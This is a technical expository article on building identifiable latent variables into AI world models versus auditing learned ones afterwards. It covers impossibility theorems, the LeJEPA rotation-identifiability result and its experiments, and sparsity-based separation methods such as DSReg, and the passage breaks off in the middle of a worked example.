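# Building identifiable variables into world models versus auditing learned ones afterwards

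## What identifiable variables are, and two ways to trust them

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. Robots and other agents use world models to test plans before carrying them out. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) applies the term to next-observation predictors, simulators and even the implicit knowledge stored in a large generative model. A world model typically compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called its internal state, and computes the next state from the current one.

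A world model can predict well while nobody knows what its internal variables stand for. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) note that accurate prediction by a video-generating model does not imply that its internal coordinates recover the variables governing the system. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor or constrain a machine through its world model. Researchers can deal with it in two broad ways, by training the model under assumptions that provably fix what each variable means or by training it freely and interpreting the variables afterwards.

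### A cup, a knife and a camera

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. The cup's position z1 and the knife's position z2 are *true latents*, quantities in the world that the robot does not observe directly. Each is measured along the table from its average place and scaled to have variance one. The robot's camera gives it an image x, which is produced from the true latents z by an unknown *observation function* g: x = g(z). This function covers everything that affects the image, including the lighting and the lens. The *encoder* f, a part of the model that engineers train, turns the image into *learned latents*, ẑ = f(x). Chaining the two functions gives a map from true latents to learned ones, h(z) = f(g(z)). In the best case, as *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero,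 2026) frames the problem, f undoes g, so h returns the positions of the cup and knife.

Suppose that z1 and z2 are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Training might produce exactly these two numbers as learned latents. It might equally well produce

y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2.

This turns the pair (z1, z2) by 45 degrees and mirrors it; in this literature, "rotation" usually includes such mirrored turns. Each new latent has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Sums and differences of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so y1 and y2 are again independent standard Gaussians, and the mixing can't be detected from their distribution.

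The rotation can't be detected from the images either. Since z1 = (y1 + y2)/√2 and z2 = (y1 − y2)/√2, a decoder that starts from y1 and y2 can undo the rotation in its first layer and then produce the same image, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) notes for generative models in general. Prediction works the same way, because a model that uses y can convert it back to z, apply the correct dynamics, and convert the result to y. It then forecasts the same frames as the model that uses z for every starting scene and every action, so forecasting error can't be used to choose between them.

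The difference appears when someone changes a variable directly. An operator notices that y1 rises whenever the cup moves right, labels it "cup", and lowers it by one unit while holding y2 fixed. The cup and the knife each move left by 0.71 units. To move only the cup one unit left, the operator would have had to lower both y1 and y2 by 0.71.

A safety specification formally states what a system must or must not bring about, and it has to refer to something in the model. For example, "the knife moves less than a centimetre" is a condition on z2. If nobody knows which learned latent, or which combination of them, represents z2, a verifier may check the condition on the wrong quantity. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which derive a quantitative guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier, therefore need variables whose meanings are known.

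The mixing can also be nonlinear. For example, we can rotate each point (z1, z2) about the origin by one radian per unit of its distance from the origin. Each point stays on its own circle, and all the points on a circle turn by the same angle. The Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin, so the distribution doesn't change. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) gives a version for latents distributed uniformly in a cube, where the rotation angle falls to zero before the walls.

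Under this twist, the first learned latent is almost exactly the cup's position when both objects are near their usual places. At a distance of 1.57, the turn reaches 90 degrees and the latent equals the knife's position with the sign reversed. About 29 per cent of scenes lie farther out. An auditor who labelled the latent from ordinary scenes would be wrong about many of the unusual ones.

### What the impossibility results prove

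Both examples lack *identifiability*, the property that every model fitting the data equally well has the same latents, up to a stated ambiguity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even infinitely many flips cannot distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. More data of the same kind or a better optimiser will not fix this, because the fault lies in the model rather than the estimation method.

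Statisticians ran into the rotation problem decades ago in factor analysis, where the observations are linear mixtures of hidden Gaussian factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) solves the problem for linear mixtures by assuming that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are the original variables. ICA recovers them up to order and scale.

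Cameras do not mix latents linearly, and in 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that independence is not enough to identify them when g may be any smooth invertible function. Their argument centres on a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Suppose x1 and x2 are the brightnesses of two pixels, each of which depends on both the cup and the knife. The construction keeps x1 as the first latent. For the second, it replaces x2 with its percentile among all cases that have the same x1. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x1 is, so the two latents are independent. Together they determine both pixels, and stretching each one separately can give it any distribution. But the first latent is just the brightness of one pixel, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes this as an absurd case, in which any observed variable could count as an independent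 component. There are infinitely many such false solutions, because the measurements can also be transformed before the construction is applied.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about methods meant to give each learned latent a single factor to represent. Let there be at least two true latents, independent, with any distributions that have densities. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. Their proof builds such a map:

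1. Replace each latent by its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo the Gaussian conversion and then the percentiles.

Latents can therefore be mixed as in the cup-and-knife example whatever the shape of their distribution, even if it is uniform and a plain rotation would change it. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish a model with separate latents from one with thoroughly mixed latents, because both generate the same images.

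Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without labels they could not pick out the models that had separated the factors well. The theorem still holds, but the experiment used small models and simple pictures, so it is less informative about current models.

Both results apply to separate snapshots and an unrestricted g. Removing either condition can make the latents identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review ways to do this with richer data: time series with enough temporal structure, distributions that change between known segments, or an extra observed variable, such as a label, that shifts how the latents vary.

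Comparing positions over time can help. Suppose the cup's position correlates at 0.9 with its own position a moment later, the knife's at 0.5, and the two objects move independently. Then z1 has no correlation with z2 a moment later, but y1 correlates with y2 a moment later at (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. A training method that requires independence across time can therefore reject the rotated pair. If both objects had the same correlation over time, the 0.2 would fall to zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

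Some restrictions on g also make the latents identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues proved that when g preserves angles locally and there are three or more latents, at most one of them Gaussian, the latents are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. Preserving volume is not enough. Some methods have proofs that don't guarantee recovery of individual variables. For example, Klindt and colleagues show that for a Gaussian world, the training objective LeJEPA recovers the latents up to an unknown rotation.

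### How much ambiguity remains

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines identifiability relative to a class of allowed transformations. The encoder identifies the true latents "up to" that class if h belongs to it. A narrower class gives a stronger guarantee and lets an overseer do more. Overseers do much of their reading with a *probe*, a small model trained on labelled examples to read a known quantity from the latents.

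| What h may be | Possible learned latents | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | The distance-dependent twist | Count on the information being present, but read it only with a flexible probe and labels from every region that matters |
| Any invertible linear map | 2z1 + z2 and z1 − 3z2 | Read each true latent with a linear probe, and move it along a fixed direction once the probe is in place |
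| A rotation | (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 | The same, and also measure distances between states correctly |
| Reordering with sign | −z2 and z1 | Put one name on each latent, then monitor or change one at a time |

With ten latents, an unknown linear map has 100 free entries. Ten noise-free labelled scenes are enough to determine it if their latent vectors are linearly independent, so even *linear identifiability* makes auditing much easier. An unknown rotation in ten dimensions still has 45 free parameters. If only the order and signs of the latents are unknown, the number of possibilities is finite, and for two latents it is eight. The overseer can find the right one by pushing first the cup and then the knife, noting each time which latent changes and in which direction. Zheng and colleagues use this last standard when they write about recovering individual latents.

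Correct distances are useful to a planner that scores a plan by its total distance from a goal state, because rotating the latent space doesn't change the score, though an arbitrary linear map can. But to follow an instruction to leave the knife alone, the planner must treat the knife differently from the cup, so it needs to know which direction in the latent space represents the knife. A guarantee that holds only up to rotation doesn't identify that direction.

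Many nonlinear methods recover each latent only up to its own invertible stretching, an ambiguity that does not fit neatly in this order. It arises because if two variables are independent, so are any functions of each taken separately, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. Such a latent still stands for one thing in the world, but the overseer needs a calibration curve to translate "one centimetre" into its units. Recovery up to stretching and recovery up to order and scale are both forms of *component-wise identifiability*. Even the strongest form leaves people to name the variables. Kori and Russo observe that two models can keep a red block and a blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions.

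### Two scores

Researchers use two standard scores to measure how closely an encoder has recovered the true latents. Computing either score requires knowing those latents, so both are used mainly in simulations and benchmarks that record them.

R² is the fraction of the variation in the true latents that is explained by a prediction from the learned latents. Researchers often use linear regression for this prediction, in which case an R² of 1 means that a linear map recovers the true latents exactly.

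The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, checks for a one-to-one match. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built on simulated scenes, gives the recipe: correlate every true latent with every learned one, pair them off so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible, and average over the pairs. For d latents and the best pairing π,

MCC = (1/d) Σ |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|.

On the running example, latents that are only swapped and flipped get a linear R² and an MCC of 1. The pair rotated by 45 degrees also gets an R² of 1, since a linear regression can undo the rotation, but its MCC is 0.71 because every correlation has that magnitude. The twist of one radian per unit of distance gets an R² of 0.63 and an MCC of 0.76. MCC alone would therefore rank the twisted encoder above the rotated one, although no linear probe can accurately recover the variables from the twisted one.

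High scores can also mislead when the true latents depend on each other. If people always put the knife down beside the cup, a latent that tracks the cup also correlates with the knife. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that mixed strongly correlated latents, and the MCC still reached 0.97. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) also warns that both scores can mislead when latents are causally linked. Having many learned latents inflates the MCC as well. Joshi and colleagues approximate the MCC of pure noise as √(2 log m / n) for m learned latents and n samples, so 10,000 noise latents would score about 0.3 on 200 samples.

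### Building in or looking in

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes two research camps. One builds models that are interpretable from the start and then tries to make them perform as well as possible. Its main example is causal representation learning, which aims to reconstruct the factors that generated the data and relies on identifiability proofs to do so. The other camp builds the best-performing model it can and then tries to explain how that model works, as mechanistic interpretability does for large language models.

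For world models, the first approach is *training-time design*, which means choosing the objective, structure and data so that a proof covers the latents before anyone inspects them. If its assumptions hold, the proof covers every model that meets the training criterion, including ones nobody has trained yet. But someone has to defend assumptions about the world, such as that cup positions follow a Gaussian distribution. A *post-hoc audit* works out what a particular trained model's latents represent by probing them, decomposing them or intervening on them. It can start with whichever model predicts best, and its conclusions are about that model.

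The impossibility theorems affect the two strategies differently because they concern learning without labels, and an auditor normally has some. A few labelled scenes are enough to reveal the 45-degree mixture of cup and knife, which no number of unlabelled images could do. But labels cover only the quantities and situations that somebody thought to label, and the twisted encoder would pass any check limited to ordinary scenes.

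Researchers disagree about which consideration weighs more. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, argue that explanations made afterwards may not reflect what the model computes, and that non-identifiability makes its behaviour hard to certify through such explanations. Rajendran and colleagues cite many experiments on vision and language models in which human concepts lay along straight directions in the internal state. This evidence suggests that unconstrained training often produces more order than any theorem guarantees, though the same may not hold for the next model or concept.

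One system can also combine the two strategies. Sandilya and colleagues freeze a pretrained video model and train only a small map on top of it, using time or control signals as the extra information that nonlinear ICA needs. Their theorem applies to the map's output if the frozen representation has kept all the information about the true state and the extra signals change the latents' behaviour in enough different ways.

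## A training objective that recovers the world's state up to a rotation

Sandilya and colleagues start from an already trained model, whereas LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, trains the encoder itself. It uses unlabeled pairs of related observations, such as two video frames taken a moment apart. In May 2026 Klindt and colleagues proved that if the world's latents are Gaussian, every encoder that fully meets LeJEPA's objective recovers them up to a rotation. The assumptions, loss function and error bound are all explicit, so this case shows in detail what training-time design can achieve.

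### The objective and the world it assumes

A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another instead of predicting pixels. LeJEPA's version has two parts. The first, *alignment*, keeps the learned latents of the two frames close together. If z and z′ are the true latents at the two moments, training minimises the average squared distance

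L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖².

An encoder could bring this to zero by sending every image to the same point, a failure called collapse. The second part, *Gaussianity*, prevents collapse by requiring the learned latents to follow a standard Gaussian distribution across the whole data set. In practice, engineers impose this with a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the latents onto many random directions and compares each projection with a Gaussian. The theorem assumes that the match is exact.

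Gaussianity is not enough by itself, because the twist of the cup and knife positions also leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged. The proof depends on combining it with alignment and with three assumptions about the world:

1. The true latents are independent, and each one changes independently of the others.
2. The latents have the same distribution at both moments.
3. The next value of each latent is a function of its current value plus noise that does not depend on that value.

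For their main theorem, Klindt and colleagues also assume that the latents are standard Gaussian and that each follows

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the same for every latent. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull back towards the average. With ρ = 0.9, a cup that is one unit to the right of its usual place will on average be 0.9 units to the right a moment later. The variance stays at 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.

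The images must also preserve all the information in the latents, and the encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are true latents. The theorem otherwise puts almost no restriction on h, so it applies to any neural network that can undo the observation function.

The Gaussian assumption is the hardest to defend. Klindt and colleagues point out that, for a given mean and variance, the Gaussian builds in the least extra structure, and that sums of many small influences tend towards it. They call these "arguments rather than evidence".

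### Why nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation

Since the learned latents have variance one, the loss for n latents can be rewritten as

L(h) = 2n − 2 Σ E[h_i(z′) h_i(z)].

Minimising the distance between the two frames is therefore the same as maximising the correlation between them. The remaining question is which functions of the true latents correlate most strongly from one moment to the next.

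Any function of a Gaussian variable z with finite variance can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, much as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The terms of the sum are uncorrelated with each other, so the function's variance divides into a linear share w₁, a quadratic share w₂, a cubic share w₃ and so on.

How much correlation a term keeps across the two frames depends on its degree. If we substitute the formula for z′ and average over the noise, the expected value of the quadratic term z′² − 1 is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²(z² − 1). The quadratic term therefore keeps a fraction ρ² of its value, whereas the linear term keeps ρ. Klindt and colleagues prove that a term of any degree d has correlation ρ^d across the two frames, and that terms of different degrees are uncorrelated. With several latents, the degrees add, so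 the product z1z2 counts as quadratic.

The correlation of any learned latent is therefore

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and every higher power of ρ is smaller than ρ, so this sum can't exceed ρ. It reaches ρ only when w₁ = 1, which means the learned latent is a linear function of the true ones. The best possible loss is therefore 2(1 − ρ)n, and an encoder that achieves it has the form h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. Because the outputs must have variance one and no correlation with each other, Q has to be a rotation. The learned latents then follow the same Ornstein–Uhlenbeck dynamics as the true ones.

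The objective rules out the twisted encoder from the earlier examples but not the rotated one. In the twisted encoder, 63 per cent of each latent's variance is linear, and the rest is of degree three or higher because reversing both positions reverses the output. With ρ = 0.9, each latent's correlation is at most 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.729 = 0.84. The correct latents reach 0.9, so they would score higher on the objective. But the pair rotated by 45 degrees also reaches 0.9, so it scores the same as the correct pair. Zheng and colleagues therefore class LeJEPA's guarantee as linear identifiability and add a training term to recover individual latents.

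### When training stops short of the optimum

No real training run reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an encoder that comes close. Let δ be the amount by which its alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for its total variance. Let ε measure how far its covariance matrix is from the identity matrix, which an exactly *whitened* encoder would have. Define

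D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Then there is a rotation Q such that

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The denominator, 2(ρ − ρ²), is how much the loss rises when one unit of variance moves from the linear term to the quadratic term. Moving it to a higher-degree term raises the loss more, so an excess loss of δ allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The second part of the bound covers stretching or skewing in the linear part.

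Consider a single latent with ρ = 0.9, and suppose that 80 per cent of the learned latent's variance is linear and 20 per cent is quadratic:

h(z) = √0.8 z + √0.2 (z² − 1)/√2.

1. Its correlation across frames is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, compared with 0.9 for the true latent.
2. Its loss is 2 − 2 × 0.882 = 0.236. The minimum is 0.2, so δ = 0.036.
3. D is 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, which is exactly the quadratic share.
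4. The variance is exactly one, so ε = 0 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.2² = 0.24.
5. The actual error is (1 − √0.8)² + 0.2, or about 0.21.

This learned latent is skewed, so it would violate a perfect Gaussian constraint. The bound still applies because it only requires the learned latents to have mean zero and be nearly whitened. When the world is Gaussian, an objective that controls only variances and covariances is enough.

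The same excess loss gives a much weaker bound when the two frames are almost identical. At ρ = 0.99, δ = 0.036 gives D = 1.8, which is more than the latent's whole variance, so the bound is uninformative. The bound also applies to error averaged over scenes and summed over latents. An error of 0.24 would be negligible if spread over a thousand latents, but all of it could fall on the one that records the knife, or on rare scenes.

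### Why the latents have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Within the class of worlds defined by the three assumptions, the linear guarantee holds only if the true latents are Gaussian. LeJEPA's exact constraint requires the learned latents to be Gaussian, so if they are a rotation of the true latents, the true latents must be Gaussian too, because rotating a Gaussian distribution leaves it Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues show that the true latents must still be Gaussian when the constraint is relaxed to whitening.

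Its proof assumes each latent moves continuously, so the best encoder finds the functions of the latents that change most slowly. For a single latent, the slowest function always rises or always falls, whatever the latent's distribution. That function is a straight line only if the latent's average drift towards its mean is proportional to its distance from the mean. In a random process with constant noise, this drift is proportional to the slope of log p, where p is the latent's probability density. The slope of log p must therefore be a straight line, which makes log p a downward parabola and p a Gaussian.

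This is the reverse of linear ICA, where Gaussian variables are the one case that can't be separated. The two results are compatible because LeJEPA removes the nonlinear distortion but leaves the variables mixed by a rotation.

Recovery can still be accurate without the exact guarantee. Suppose a cup wanders at random between walls at −1 and 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere between them. (The walls put this case slightly outside the theorem's assumptions.) Its slowest function is sin(πz/2), which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at the ends. A whitened encoder would learn this curve, and a linear probe could still explain 98.6 per cent of the variation in the cup's position. Recovery would be worse for a knife that spends its time either on a rack or on a chopping board. The knife's slowest function is close to a switch between the two places, so the learned latent would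 hardly change with small movements on the board, even though a specification that limits the knife to a centimetre of movement depends on them.

If all latents share one non-Gaussian distribution and one speed, Klindt and colleagues expect whitened training to recover them up to a common monotonic stretching followed by a rotation, but they leave the rigorous proof to future work. In a critical review in *Close Read*, Rice University doctoral student Zeyu Yang suggests that this version may be the one that applies to real data. Yang accepts the converse result but finds it stated slightly more strongly than its proof supports, because heavy-tailed distributions may lack the neatly ordered slow functions on which the proof relies. Klindt and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because assuming a straight-line solution already forces the distribution to be Gaussian.

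The converse does not extend to every world or objective. Directions and joint angles, for instance, lie on spheres and circles, where latents can't be Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the true latents are spread evenly over a sphere, and training pushes the learned latents towards the same distribution, the best encoder again recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. The error bound is even tighter. For directions in three-dimensional space, quadratic distortions have correlation ρ³ instead of ρ², so at ρ = 0.9 the excess loss in the worked example would allow a nonlinear error of only 0.105.

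They also trained encoders on rendered images with matching and mismatching targets. A spherical target recovered a camera's viewing direction with an R² of 0.998, while a Gaussian target reached only 0.669. Much of that gap arises because the Gaussian encoder had only two outputs for a direction's three coordinates, so a linear probe could not have scored much above two thirds. A test with 128-dimensional latents is more informative because the Gaussian encoder had enough outputs for every coordinate. It still reached only 0.795, while the matching target reached 0.967.

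*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) instead assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian, and proves identifiability for predictive models without requiring the latents to be Gaussian.

### Latents that change at different speeds

*Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) surveys this literature and groups the theorem with other results on when a Gaussian target is compatible with the most predictable features. The two can become incompatible if some latents change much faster than others.

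In the earlier example, the correlation over time was 0.9 for the cup's position and 0.5 for the knife's. The square of the cup's position, suitably centred, has a correlation of 0.81. A whitened encoder with two outputs therefore does better by recording the cup's position and its square than by recording the positions of the cup and the knife, so the knife disappears from the representation. An exact Gaussian constraint would rule out this pair, but Klindt and colleagues observed the same substitution in encoders they trained. Avoiding it requires the lowest correlation to be higher than the square of the highest, so if the cup's is 0.9, the knife's must be above 0.81.

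Yang argues that this condition belongs in the statement of the theorem, since an object's position and the room's lighting are unlikely to change at the same rate. The condition appears in an appendix that compares LeJEPA with slow feature analysis, an older method with essentially the same objective. One version of slow feature analysis extracts the latents one at a time, using their different speeds to identify each one. But its errors accumulate from one latent to the next, and Klindt and colleagues put its practical limit at about six latents. LeJEPA trains all its outputs together and adds up their correlations. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged even when the speeds differ, so small differences in speed don't remove the ambiguity.

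Recovery also depends on how many outputs the encoder has. In a world with eight latents, an encoder with four outputs kept a four-dimensional part of the state almost intact and lost the rest, giving an R² of 0.49. The theory does not determine which part survives. In two small worlds, Klindt and colleagues found the true number of latents without labels by adding outputs until the encoder no longer spread its variance evenly across them.

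### Tests in synthetic worlds

The first experiments distorted two Gaussian latents in four ways, one of which was a faster version of the twist. The twisted observations were already Gaussian, so an untrained encoder that copied its input would have satisfied the Gaussian constraint. LeJEPA still undid the twist up to a rotation, which confirms that alignment supplies the information that the constraint lacks. When the Gaussian penalty made up half of the loss, R² fell to about zero. The best settings gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 to 0.005, with ρ between 0.9 and 0.95, and reached an R² above 0.97.

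Klindt and colleagues then increased the number of latents from 2 to 4,096. They compared SIGReg with VICReg, which constrains only variances and covariances, and with InfoNCE, which pushes the representations of unrelated observations apart. The table gives the R² of a linear map that predicts the true latents, first from the raw observations and then from each encoder's output.

| Latents | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
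|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.999998 | 0.999996 | 0.951 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 0.99994 | 0.99994 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batches of 256 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batches of 1,024 | 0.768 | 0.9994 | not tested | not tested |

SIGReg and VICReg stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 latents. InfoNCE failed with far fewer latents because its similarity measure had a fixed width. In high dimensions, points were so far apart that every similarity rounded to zero, which left no training signal.

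At 4,096 latents and the usual batch size of 256, all three methods made the latents harder to read than they were in the raw observations. Raising the batch size to 1,024 restored SIGReg to 0.9994, but quadrupling the number of random projections made no difference. Klindt and colleagues explain that a batch smaller than the number of latents can't reveal their full covariance. That can be only part of the reason, because training succeeded at a batch size of 256 with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 latents, which are also more than the batch size. The researchers have not found the batch size at which the failure begins.

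These scores show that training can find the optimum when the encoder suits the task. Each encoder used the distortion's architecture in reverse, which removes one possible cause of failure but, as Yang notes, makes the inversion easy. Klindt and colleagues also report a score of 0.989 for a general-purpose network with eight latents, but no comparable test covers thousands of latents.

World models usually contain a predictor, which computes the next latents from the current ones, but the objective in the theorem compares the two frames directly. Adding a linear predictor to the same small network gave an R² of 0.987, and the predictor learned to multiply each latent by ρ, as the true dynamics do. A nonlinear predictor gave 0.988, but no theorem covers that case, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted encoder without increasing the loss.

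To test the converse, Klindt and colleagues varied the shape of the latents' distribution from very heavy-tailed, through Laplace and Gaussian, to nearly uniform. Recovery was best at the Gaussian for all three objectives and all four distortions. With heavy tails, VICReg deteriorated quickly, while SIGReg kept a high R² over a wide range of shapes. So although the theory makes the full Gaussian constraint unnecessary in a Gaussian world, the constraint is useful in case the world is not Gaussian. Recovery was much poorer in a simulated robot arm moved by a trained policy, where several assumptions failed at once.

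### What the computer check covers

Klindt and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, earlier results or stated axioms. Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain everything the proofs need, so the researchers entered several background results as axioms. For the main theorem, these include the rule that a term of degree d has correlation ρ^d, and the fact that a function with only a degree-one term is linear. For the converse, they assumed that a density whose logarithm has a linear slope is Gaussian. For the approximate version, they assumed two facts about splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts.

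Lean checked the reasoning that connects these results. It confirmed, for instance, that the weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on can't exceed ρ and equals ρ only when all the weight is on the first term. Yang, who inspected the files, concludes that Lean verified "the algebra, not the analysis". The check therefore adds less confidence than the phrase "formally verified" suggests, but the assumed results are classical, so this is little reason to doubt the theorem.

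Klindt and colleagues originally stated that Gaussian latents, together with the three general assumptions, force the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck transition. A reader, Siddharth Ancha, pointed out that they don't. For example, at each step a latent can change sign if it lies between −1 and 1, and then follow the usual formula. Its distribution stays Gaussian and its noise stays additive, but the correlation between successive values drops to about 0.6ρ, and the Hermite argument no longer applies. Klindt and colleagues now describe the transition as a modelling choice that continuous motion with constant noise would justify. Their list of statements checked in Lean does not include the original claim.

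## Separating individual variables by what each one affects

Studying the latents' distribution cannot remove the rotation that LeJEPA leaves, so separating the cup's position from the knife's requires other evidence, such as what each variable affects. Moving the cup changes some pixels and moving the knife changes others, whereas changing a latent that mixes the two positions changes both groups.

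### Earlier ways to build structure in

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a scene's dynamics. Its example has a tree, a robot and a ball, and a remote control that drives only the robot. If two latents each mix the robot's position with the tree's, the remote control affects both instead of one. The method therefore learns the latents together with a graph of which actions and past latents affect each one, and it limits the number of connections in that graph. It also assumes that latents don't affect each other within a single time step. If the actions and past latents have sufficiently varied effects, the true graph determines which latents can remain mixed. For some graphs none can, and the model recovers every latent up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each.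 The experiments used only synthetic data.

Other methods restrict the decoder, the part of a model that turns latents back into an image. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) requires the image to be a sum of partial images, each generated from its own block of latents. The paper proves that perfect reconstruction then recovers each true block, up to order and an invertible map inside the block. The proof assumes that the partial images are sufficiently nonlinear functions of their blocks and that the training scenes form one connected range, but it allows the latents to depend on each other. In pictures of two balls moving in two dimensions, an additive decoder scored 92 out of 100 for matching blocks to balls, while an unrestricted decoder scored 54, although it also reconstructed the pictures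 well. The researchers left out pictures of one ball hiding behind another because a sum can't represent them.

Identifying object slots, which are groups of latents that each describe one object, relies on a similar restriction. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues assume that in any scene each pixel depends on at most one slot, and that no object splits into parts that share no information. They prove that an invertible encoder recovers the true slots, up to order and an invertible map inside each slot, if its decoder also keeps the slots to separate pixels. Reflections, translucent objects and the edges where one object covers another break the pixel assumption. A follow-up, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), proves that autoencoders with suitably structured decoders can also handle new combinations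 of objects.

Blocks and slots would give the household robot one group of latents for the cup and another for the knife, but position, size and colour could still be mixed within the cup's group. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, aim for individual latents instead. Their main condition is that, for every latent, some group of observed variables has only that latent in common. If the true latents are also independent, a model that fits the data with the fewest dependencies recovers each one up to order and stretching. In their example of recording animals in a safari park, the condition is plausible when the microphones are spread out but fails when they are so close together that every microphone picks up every animal.

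All four methods train a model that can reproduce the observations. A JEPA does not, so these proofs don't directly apply to it.

### Counting dependencies

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues introduced DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization), which uses structure to separate latents without a decoder. It relies on each latent's *dependency footprint*, the set of observed variables it affects. These variables might be the brightnesses of individual pixels or averages over small image patches. The Jacobian D(z) = ∂x/∂z is a table of derivatives with a row for each observed variable and a column for each latent. An entry is active if it differs from zero in more than a negligible share of scenes, and a latent's footprint is the set of active entries in its column.

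Suppose latent A affects observed variables 1 and 2, and latent B affects only variable 3. There are three active dependencies. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

y1 = (A + B)/√2 and y2 = (A − B)/√2.

As with the cup and the knife, changing either y1 or y2 changes both A and B. Each rotated latent therefore affects all three observed variables, which makes six dependencies. Even a one-degree rotation gives six. The count returns to three only when each new latent is A or B, possibly with its sign reversed.

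DSReg uses this difference to choose a rotation. If training gives h(z) = Qz for an unknown rotation Q, applying a further rotation R gives candidate latents Rh(z). By the chain rule, the Jacobian with respect to these latents is D(z)QᵀRᵀ. DSReg searches for the R that leaves the fewest active entries in this matrix.

### When the sparsest rotation is the right one

Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest rotation recovers every true latent up to order and sign, given linear identifiability and two further assumptions.

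*Structural Diversity* requires that no two latents affect exactly the same set of variables. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. If A affected all three variables and B only the third, there would be four dependencies before a 45-degree rotation and six afterwards, so the count would still reveal the mixing. If both latents affected all three variables, there would be six dependencies before and after, and the count would not reveal it.

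Allowing one footprint to contain another matters because, in ordinary scenes, the room's lighting affects every pixel that the cup affects. Zheng, Ng and Zhang's condition rules out such scenes, because any group of pixels that all depend on the cup also all depend on the lighting. Zheng and colleagues prove that Structural Diversity is strictly weaker than this condition and three related ones.

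The second assumption, *functional no-cancellation*, prevents a mixture from looking simpler than its ingredients. Suppose the observed variables are

x1 = A + B, x2 = A + B and x3 = A.

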